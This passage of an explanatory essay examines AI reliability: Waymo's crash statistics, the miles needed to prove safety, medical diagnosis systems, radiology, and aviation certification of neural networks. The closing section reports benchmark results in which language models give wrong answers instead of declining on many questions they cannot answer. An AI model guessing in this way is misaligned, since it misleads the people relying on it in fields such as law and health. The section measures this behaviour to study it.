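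Promising methods may be hard to identify because some show their full benefit only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by only 10% in a small training run but fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. A university laboratory that saw only the small run might dismiss it. *Physics of Language Models* found that even training with eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens did not reveal differences between designs in one kind of multi-step reasoning. Artificial tasks built for the purpose revealed them at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost per run. If such tests prove reliable, they could make the next method easier to spot.

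Whether reasoning models were a new paradigm depends on what one compares. They use the same kind of network and the same pretraining as earlier language models, and Pachocki says that current methods mostly use what pretraining provides. In support of this view, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models without reinforcement learning solved at least as many problems as versions trained with it when both were allowed many attempts at each problem. But the trained versions had received far less reinforcement learning than o3, so the result may not hold for the leading systems.

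There is also a good case for calling the change to reasoning models new, since o3 far surpassed GPT-4o without predicting text noticeably better. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles designed to resist memorization, GPT-4o scored about 5% and o3 scored 76%. Although o3 was technically an extension of existing methods, it behaved like a new S-curve for forecasting purposes, because extrapolating from pretraining would have missed most of the gain.

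### Why an unknown successor widens the forecast

A forecast that extends past progress already assumes that new methods will keep arriving at roughly the past rate. If they arrive at random, once every four years on average, the chance of exactly one in the next four years is only 37%. There is also a 37% chance of none, which would put progress behind the trend, and a 26% chance of two or more, which would put it ahead. Real discoveries don't follow such a simple rule, but uncertainty about their timing should widen the range of forecast dates in both directions.

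Limits on the current method can also lead to the next one sooner. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that developers facing a cap on pretraining would work more on reinforcement learning and use the time to find better ways to train. A chip shortage might redirect research in the same way, though it would leave fewer chips to test the results.

Safety-critical uses add a further delay between developing a better method and getting permission to rely on it. Suppose a fleet has 100 serious crashes in 100 million miles, and a new driving model would prevent 90 of them but cause 50 others in situations the old model handled well. Crashes would fall by 40%, but a test based on the old crashes would show a 90% reduction. Engineers would discover the new failures only through fresh testing or on the road.

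The company can reuse some evidence, including its recorded hazards, its knowledge of local streets and its tests of brakes and backup computers. Even so, a change can take a long time. Waymo unveiled its sixth-generation system in August 2024 and didn't begin operating it without a human driver until February 2026, even though it could draw on years of experience with the fifth. Less of the old evidence would apply after a more fundamental change of method.

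A car that used continual learning would change with every trip, so it would soon be running software that nobody had tested, and this would remain true for as long as it kept learning. A company could instead pool its fleet's experience, train one new version centrally and test it before release. The cars would lose the immediate learning Sutton wants, but engineers would know which version their safety evidence applied to.

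## What the driving record shows and how much it proves

Hopeful and gloomy forecasts about driverless cars are now old enough to check. The cars have also driven enough miles to support some firm conclusions about injuries, but not yet about deaths.

### Promises and doubts since 2015

In December 2015 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told *Fortune* that complete autonomy was about two years away. In October 2016 he promised a drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 with nobody touching the controls. In 2019 he predicted a million robotaxis within about a year, and in July 2025 he expected Tesla's robotaxi service to reach half the US population by the end of that year. Tesla missed all of these dates. Its first paying robotaxi passengers, in Austin in June 2025, rode with a Tesla employee in the car. By July 2026 the company's robotaxis had covered only 380,000 miles without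 an employee on board, according to Electrek.

Waymo was also too optimistic. In March 2018 it said a planned fleet of up to 20,000 Jaguars could provide a million rides a day by about 2022. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put Waymo's whole fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 cars in October 2026.

Among the doubters, Rodney Brooks predicted in January 2018 that before 2032 no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a restricted part of a major US city. In October 2022, weeks before Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, *Bloomberg Businessweek* published an article titled "Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere".

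Waymo had then driven about a million rider-only miles, with no human driver in the car. The total reached 56.7 million by January 2025 and 271.3 million by June 2026. In June 2024 the company opened its San Francisco service to everyone, eight years before Brooks's earliest date. A strict judge could object that people sometimes help the cars remotely.

Musk predicted a car that could drive itself almost anywhere, and nobody has built one. His missed deadlines were a poor guide to the progress of Waymo, which used more types of sensor and detailed maps, and operated in a small approved area. Anyone who judged the whole field by Tesla's promises in 2022 would have dismissed driverless taxis just before they began to spread.

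### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo now operates in 15 American metropolitan areas. In late 2025 it was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. In August 2026 California's utilities commission approved a larger service area, adding Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). In October Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles of coverage in five areas, including Nashville and Orlando (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

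Waymo publishes its crash rates and the data behind them. Its September 2026 release covers all 271.3 million rider-only miles up to June, in five areas. Its cars had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. The count includes every crash that injured anyone, inside or outside the Waymo, regardless of fault.

For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the reduction was 95%, with about 3 crashes compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. Because the count is so small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

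The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by American car insurers. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers took the crash reports that companies had to file with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, and incidents with the automation switched off. They then judged from each remaining report whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymos.

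Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, 68% below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, Smart Cities Dive reports. IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

The results vary more by city. The IIHS column covers all police-reportable crashes up to 2024, while the others cover injury crashes up to June 2026.

| Area | Waymo's miles | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo's estimate | IIHS estimate |
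|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% lower | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% lower | 71% lower |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% lower | 4% higher |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% lower | Not covered |

Austin's result in the IIHS study is probably noise. Waymo had only begun limited operation there in 2024, and IIHS warns that the sample was small. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in the city, with an injury rate lower than its average in other cities.

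The San Francisco result is harder to dismiss, because Waymo drove there a lot during the study period. Minor crashes may have fallen less than injury crashes, and the two human benchmarks differ. The gap is a good reason not to quote 90% as the reduction in all crashes.

### How the human benchmark works

Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven too little for a comparison. Police never hear about many crashes, so it also corrects the injury rate with a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported:

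corrected rate = recorded rate / (1 − 0.32)

The correction raises the human benchmark by 47%, from about 2.56 to 3.77. Without it, Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or for crashes in which an airbag went off.

Another adjustment gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes. The adjustment matters most in a city like San Francisco, whose benchmark is more than three times Phoenix's. But even if San Francisco's benchmark were three times too high, Waymo's injury rate there would still be 70% lower.

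People who make their own comparisons often divide all crashes by all miles, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Waymo counts each of its cars that crashes, so the human figure has to count every crashed car too. In the United States in 2022, that raises the human rate of police-reported crashes from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles.

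Critics can fairly object that the average human is a low standard, because the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is unknown. But old cars made little difference to the results of a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, which covered 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for all drivers and 90% lower than those for drivers of recent models.

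Driverless cars also carry fewer people who could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes happened with nobody aboard the driverless car. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes Jang compared and in 66% of the human-driven ones. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only cars with passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

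Empty seats make the injury figures a weaker measure of driving skill, though a crash that hurts nobody is still a better outcome. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle were also 82% lower. This reply is strong and suggests that empty seats explain little of the total reduction.

The IIHS figure depends on companies' accounts of their crashes. Jang used a language model to apply a similar reasonable-person standard to these accounts and found that some omit important facts. For example, the model classed 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment as too minor to report because the account never mentioned the airbag. IIHS researchers counted any crash with an airbag deployment as reportable, which guards against that error. The difference from human drivers would disappear only if the researchers had missed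 more than two-thirds of Waymo's reportable crashes.

IIHS also compared crashes that people should report with crashes that they did report. People leave out about half, which makes human drivers look better than they are. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but the independent study makes it very likely that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers on the city streets where they operate.

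### The crashes that remain

*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag went off. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 more, another road user hit it from a different direction. Two crashes involved no contact with the Waymo. Only four left real doubt about who was to blame, including one in which a Waymo braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour before hitting a child near a school in Santa Monica.

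Waymo wrote these accounts, but data on crash types are consistent with them. Jang estimated the ratio of crashes in which a driverless car hit the vehicle in front to crashes in which another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers as a group, that ratio is 1. For driverless cars, it was about 0.12 in the more severe crashes.

Excessive braking, which can cause other drivers to hit a car, can't be the main explanation for this ratio, because IIHS found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than into human-driven cars. It does happen, though. Understanding AI describes a crash in which a Waymo stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed and another driver ran into the Waymo.

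Waymo's clearest mistakes involve cars stopping where it was dangerous to stop, even though stopping is usually the safest fallback. In October 2025 a routing error sent a car onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Two minutes later, a driver swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. In Arizona a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the car.

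Remote workers also help Waymo's cars, though the company says an outside audit found that the cars still count as autonomous. The crash rates therefore describe the whole operation, including maps, maintenance and remote staff. They are good evidence that the service is safe, but weaker evidence of what its neural networks could do alone.

### Recalls and the freeway order

Some dangerous behaviour never appears in crash rates because nobody happened to get hurt. American regulators handle it partly through recalls. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means the company reports a safety defect and sends its cars new software.

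Parks reports in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* that Waymo had recalled its cars six times by June 2026. Earlier recalls dealt with chains, gates, utility poles and towed vehicles, then with stopped school buses in December 2025 and flooded roads in May 2026. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board were also examining the crash that injured the child in Santa Monica.

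The June recall concerned freeways, where Waymo had begun carrying passengers in November 2025. NHTSA (2026) warned that the software in the 3,871 recalled cars could let them enter a closed construction zone "and continue driving at speed". *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (Miller, 2026) reports more than a dozen such incidents. Waymo had already paused its freeway service and promised a software update.

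The problem came back when Waymo's cars later returned to freeways. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and that three more cars did so on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing all traffic on a freeway, and drove onto the shoulder.

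On 17 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It recalled all 4,488 of its cars, and by the end of the month its only remedy was still to keep them off freeways. A separate recall the same day covered cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled, a fault Waymo had already fixed.

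The 11 closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not raise Waymo's published crash rate even if it included freeways. Yet a car driving fast through a work zone could kill several people. A low crash rate on city streets does not rule out an imminent hazard on freeways, which are a different operating domain.

### Tesla, Zoox, Cruise and the Chinese services

Nobody can calculate similar rates for Waymo's American rivals, because companies have to report crashes but not miles driven. Tesla also removes almost all the important details from its crash reports, according to Understanding AI. The company reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to March 2026. Even 380,000 unsupervised miles without an injury crash would prove little, because at Waymo's human benchmark for Austin, ordinary drivers would have about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance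 and a 29% chance of having none.

Amazon's Zoox began carrying the public in 2025. It reported five injury crashes from August 2025 to March 2026, some with a test driver aboard. That number cannot be compared with Waymo's without Zoox's driverless mileage.

One severe failure, and the company's handling of it, mattered more for Cruise than millions of ordinary miles. Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company and had been Waymo's main competitor. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car stopped with her underneath, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. By then the company had lost roughly $5 billion since 2018, according to InsideEVs, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

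In China, Baidu's Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles. That makes its experience comparable to Waymo's, but China's government publishes no crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove posts about the cars' failures.

In early April, Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan, including on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A fault that affects every car at once is a different kind of risk from a car's occasional mistakes. A fleet can drive for years at a very low crash rate before such a fault appears and then have many failures in an hour.

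### How many miles prove a car safe

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out the basic statistics of proving safety by driving in 2016. In *Driving to Safety*, they asked how far cars would have to travel without a failure to show that their failure rate is below some limit F. For a confidence level C, the number of miles is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

At 95% confidence the top line is ln(0.05), or about −3. When F is tiny, the bottom line is almost exactly −F, so

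n ≈ 3 / F

Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over 275 million miles, and would have only a 5% chance of causing none.

A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 40,000 miles a year covers 120 million miles a year, so it would need about 2.3 years without a death. Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars running day and night, which would need 12.5 years. They concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before selling them. Google's 55 cars had driven only 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015, nearly always with someone ready to take over.

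Waymo's cars have now driven 271.3 million miles, almost exactly the distance the formula requires, but people have died in crashes involving them. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing one person. That September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo turning into a parking lot, and another car then hit and killed him. In August 2026, after the period covered by the latest data, a driver in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo (CBS News, 2026, *Man dies after being hit by car*).

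Human drivers or riders caused the first impact in all three crashes. A rate of deaths per mile still has to include these crashes, because the human rate also counts crashes in which the driver was blameless. Each death increases the distance needed to show a rate below 1.09.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
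| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo has had at least two deaths in 271 million miles, which is far too few miles to tell how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. At the human rate, there would be about three deaths over the same distance, so the count is consistent with cars that are much safer than people, about as safe, or somewhat worse. Waymo itself says it has too few miles to reach a conclusion about deaths.

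Excluding deaths that Waymo's cars did not cause would reduce its count to zero, but the human benchmark would have to exclude such deaths too. If that halved the human rate, Waymo would need to drive 550 million miles without causing a death to show that its own rate is no higher.

If the cars are as safe as the injury data suggest, the result could be clear before long. A fleet with one-fifth of the human death rate would have a better than 90% chance of passing the test by 711 million miles. Waymo reported in its March 2026 safety update that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace it would reach 711 million miles in the summer of 2028, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

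Stricter standards require many more miles. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses a lower limit of 0.71 failures per 100 million miles and a safety factor of two, which together require 844 million failure-free miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are more common than deaths, so they take far less driving to measure. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the formula for failure-free miles gives about 4 million, which is why the evidence on injuries is already strong.

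A company also has to choose its test distance in advance. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that extending a failed test makes it easier for an unsafe car to pass by luck. It adds that the formula, from an international safety standard for cars, works only if the test covers the hazards the car will meet in use. For example, a billion miles on sunny streets would not establish a failure rate in snow.

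The national death rate is an imperfect comparison because it includes motorcycles, rural roads and freeways, while most of Waymo's miles are on city streets. A death rate below the national average would not by itself prove that Waymo's cars are safer than people driving on those streets.

### New software and new cities

The arithmetic treats every mile as a trial of the same car under the same conditions, but Waymo changes its software often and its figures combine all versions. The company argues that recent driving dominates the total, and more than half of its rider-only miles date from after September 2025. Splitting the data by version would also leave too few crashes in each group to compare.

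New software could make serious crashes more common without anyone noticing for a long time. Waymo drives about 17 million miles a month, which at its past rate means about 12 injury crashes. If a bad update doubled that rate, there would be about 23, and analysts would probably notice within a month or two. But Waymo has had only about 3 serious crashes in 271 million miles, or about one every five months at its current mileage. If that rate doubled, there would be one about every two and a half months, and it could take years to tell the change from bad luck.

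A company therefore can't use crash counts to approve a new version before release. Waymo relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It tests each candidate version in simulation and against recorded hazards, then uses later crash rates to check whether its approval process works. This is sensible, but outsiders can't reproduce most of the tests, although they can reproduce the crash rates.

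A new city raises a similar difficulty. Insurers have a standard way to combine limited local experience with a longer record from elsewhere, which they call credibility weighting:

estimate = Z × local rate + (1 − Z) × rate elsewhere

Z = m / (m + k)

Here m is the number of miles driven in the new city, and k depends on how much cities differ. If k were 10 million miles, the first 5 million miles in a new city would get a weight of one-third. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this kind of weighting to robotaxi insurance when the operating domain changes. The value of k should be larger when the new place is less like the old ones. Waymo's existing record might count for very little in a place with heavy snow.

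So far Waymo's safety has carried over well between cities. After 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, according to the company's June 2026 update. In the five metropolitan areas for which Waymo publishes separate results, its injury rates lie between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, a much narrower range than the human benchmarks. But none of the five gets much snow, and Waymo also operates in ten other areas for which it has published no separate results.

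The California utilities commission's August letter (CPUC, 2026) covered both new areas and a new vehicle, the Ojai. If crash rates rose afterwards, it would be hard to tell whether the streets, the vehicle or the software was the cause.

### The 2018 argument, eight years later

Within approved areas, the critics of 2018 were wrong to expect that unfamiliar situations would keep deep learning from replacing drivers. The cars have driven 271 million miles on busy streets and made a good start in Atlanta. They must have met an enormous number of situations that nobody had recorded, and they handled most of them safely. That is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the critics' claim, that a car would need training examples of nearly every scenario.

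Piekniewski and Marcus could reply that they were criticizing deep learning, and that Waymo also uses maps, lidar, checks on the planned path and remote staff. This is a fair defence of their view of neural networks, but it doesn't make the forecast right, because companies were always free to build cars that way.

Their explanation of what would go wrong has held up better. Waymo's recalls repeatedly involved situations where something temporary overrides the usual rules of the road, such as a school bus with its lights flashing, an officer's hand signal or a line of cones. A new driver learns from a few words that cones mean a lane is closed. Waymo's cars were still entering closed freeway lanes months after the company first recalled them for doing so, even though construction zones are common and the company had many recordings of the cars' mistakes.

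The record also bears on whether progress is tapering. An early study of 7.1 million rider-only miles, which Jang cites, found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. The latest release, which covers 38 times as many miles, shows 82% fewer. By this measure, Waymo has become only slightly safer relative to human drivers.

That comparison is rough because the benchmark changed and Waymo moved into harder areas over the same period. Better driving can also prevent only so many crashes when most of the remaining ones begin with someone else's mistake. A flat reduction therefore doesn't prove that the driving software stopped improving. But the published data contain no sign of further nines of reliability, and they don't support the idea that more miles automatically bring them.

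The critics' case still holds outside approved areas. IIHS notes that level 5 cars do not yet exist. Waymo's cars drive 4 million miles a week, about one in every 15,000 miles that Americans drive. When they had trouble on freeways, and at first on flooded roads, Waymo restricted where they could go. That is a good way to run a safe taxi service, but a car meant to go anywhere cannot rely on it.

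Freeway construction zones are now a fair test of the disagreement. The critics' remaining argument will be weaker if Waymo's next update can handle new layouts of cones and barriers in cities where its engineers never recorded them. If the cars return only to freeways where Waymo receives advance notice of every closure, Waymo will have expanded their operating domain without fixing the weakness the critics described.

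## Medicine, aviation and other high-stakes uses

Waymo could build a safety record because its crashes are easy to count and its cars can usually stop when something goes wrong. Hospitals, aircraft makers and companies that use AI agents often lack one or both of these advantages. In their fields, a capable system may take years to be approved or may be used only to advise people.

### A simulated clinic

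Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

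*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the design. One language model plays all five doctors on a panel. One doctor ranks the most likely diagnoses, and another picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. The other three look for contrary evidence, object to expensive tests of little value, and check the panel's work for errors. After each debate, the panel asks the patient a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

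In place of a real patient, a second model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when the panel requests it. If the panel orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, this model generates a plausible result, because a missing result would suggest that the test was irrelevant. A third model grades the diagnosis and accepts it if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the correct one.

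In one case, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, used without the panel, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong after $3,431 of tests. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitizer and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

Most of the system's accuracy comes from the underlying model. In the 2025 version, o3 alone diagnosed 78.6% of the hard cases, and the panel raised that to 81.9% while cutting the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735. IT Home's *Microsoft launches an AI medical diagnosis system* (2026, in Chinese) reports that the *Science* study also attributes much of the improvement to better base models. Diagnosis has therefore gained directly from general progress in language models, and would gain less if that progress slowed.

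The scores overstate the system's advantage over doctors. The physicians were generalists working alone, who would normally call a specialist for such patients. The emergency scores also can't be representative of ordinary practice. A 2022 review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality estimated that emergency departments misdiagnose patients in about 5.7% of visits, whereas the physicians in Microsoft's simulation got 53% of cases wrong. The simulated task must be much harder than the usual job, or the grading much stricter.

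A more serious gap, Nori and colleagues point out, is that none of the *New England Journal* patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so those cases can't be used to measure how often the system finds disease that isn't there. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 people with a certain symptom are seriously ill, and a system detects 95% of them but also raises a false alarm for 10% of the others. It would flag about 9.5 sick people and 99 of the others, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Some of the people wrongly flagged would then have biopsies or other procedures that carry risks.

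Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO next at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where it will assess patients in the emergency waiting room, according to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026). Researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who examine the same patients independently. EconoTimes reports no start date. The comparison will fill part of the gap, but agreement with physicians wouldn't show that patients would recover better.

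In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested an AI adviser in 39,849 patient visits. The software read clinicians' notes during the visit and flagged possible mistakes, but the clinicians made the decisions. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the adviser made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. Penda had to coach its staff before they acted on many of the warnings, and a better model would not have removed that need.

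### Radiology ten years after Hinton's forecast

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists. He thought deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Those ten years have passed, and radiologists remain in demand. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that average pay had reached $520,000, up 48% since 2015. By then the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 900 AI products for radiology. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

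Part of the delay came from the technology. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that they often did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from. Since pneumonia was far more common among one hospital's patients than another's, they could use the hospital as a shortcut. Marcus described this kind of failure outside the training data the same year.

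The rest of the delay has little to do with the models' ability. In one study that Mousa cites, radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also plan scans, advise other doctors and perform procedures. Faster reading can increase demand for radiologists if hospitals respond by ordering more scans.

The best evidence that AI can take over some of radiologists' reading comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of almost 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, and only those with the highest scores went to two radiologists. This cut the number of readings by 44%, and the radiologists found 29% more cancers.

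A higher detection rate could simply mean that doctors found more harmless tumours, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. They reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse.

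The trial began enrolling women in April 2021, so this result took nearly five years. Developers can release several generations of software in that time, and each could make different mistakes. A radiologist also still read every mammogram in the trial, so the result supports halving most of the reading work but not removing radiologists.

Some narrower products work without a doctor. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In a trial with 900 patients at primary care clinics, it detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the rest. That is at most one nine of reliability, or about 90%. The FDA could accept this because the disease usually progresses slowly, the software checks for only one condition, and patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist. Many of them would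 otherwise have had no eye examination. Like Waymo, the company limited the conditions in which its system operates until the remaining failures were tolerable.

### One failure in a billion hours

Conventional control systems have been able to land airliners in fog since the 1960s, long before deep learning. But aviation has no accepted way to show that a learned system is safe enough for the most critical functions.

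Regulators require that any single failure condition that would destroy an aircraft occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They derived this figure from historical accident rates. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance among them:

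(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) × (1 / 100) = 1 / 1,000,000,000

No manufacturer could prove this by flying. Proof would take three billion hours without a failure, according to the formula Kalra and Paddock applied to cars. All the world's jet airliners together would need about 50 years to fly that many hours. If a vision network made no errors on a million independent test images, that would show only that its error rate is below about three in a million on images like those in the test.

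Engineers can combine the measured failure rates of separate hardware parts, but this doesn't work for software, because identical copies contain the same mistakes. Aviation standards therefore require more rigorous development as the consequences of an error grow, from level D for minor effects to level A for catastrophic ones.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why this process doesn't suit neural networks. Engineers normally write down everything the software must do and trace each line of code back to a requirement. But a network's behaviour comes from its training data, and nobody can trace one of its millions of parameters to a requirement. Engineers also check that their tests run all the code. Every input to a network uses practically all of its neurons, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage while providing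 almost no evidence that the network works correctly.

Regulators have therefore kept learned systems out of the most safety-critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, will at first accept them only below assurance levels A and B, the two strictest. Developers can't avoid the restriction by placing a network inside a larger conventional system and claiming a lower level for it. EASA's 2024 guidance also covers only models that stay fixed after approval, which excludes the continual learning that Sutton wants.

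The guidance is slowly expanding. In June 2026, EASA published a draft on reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the responsible human may be elsewhere or absent (EASA, 2026). Its first proposed rules on AI are narrower, covering AI that assists people or works with them in a team. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply those rules to particular parts of aviation.

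The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), prefers to learn from individual projects. An early case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose this function because a bad recommendation would have only minor effects, which put it at level D. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would be enough, including the conditions in which the network may operate, the origin of its training data and its test results.

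American and European committees are also writing a joint standard, but Bezzecchi and colleagues report that its first version covers only levels C and D. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network, and the agency wants more evidence about the finished one. Because manufacturers sell aircraft worldwide, this disagreement may mean they have to certify the same system twice.

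A different approach is to pair the network with a simple conventional monitor that takes over when the aircraft approaches a safety limit. Engineers would then have to certify the monitor to the highest level, which they know how to do. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport library, assesses this and other techniques and concludes that certification still needs significant advances. Like Mobileye's rule for following distance, such a monitor can't easily make up for perception errors, such as a vision network mistaking a taxiway for a runway.

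Weitering (2024) notes in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that EASA expected fully autonomous airliners around 2050, while the FAA gave no dates. Better models alone would do little to make autonomous airliners possible sooner, but better methods for proving how a network behaves in unfamiliar conditions could. AI might help researchers find those methods.

### Agents that guess

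Companies increasingly give AI agents work with real consequences, such as changing software, handling claims or answering legal questions. An agent's mistake is less likely than a pilot's to kill someone, but it can be just as hard to notice.

One cause of such mistakes is that models give wrong answers when they could decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions in fields including law and health. In tests in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. The share was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

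Suppose two models can each answer 60% of the questions correctly. If one guesses on 59% of the rest and the other on 4%, they will give wrong answers to 24% and 1.6% of all questions. That is a more than tenfold reduction in errors, or over one "nine" of reliability, with the same number of correct answers. But a model with a low guessing rate may still answer few questions correctly, since one that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero. An agent that can look facts up should also do better than this test suggests.

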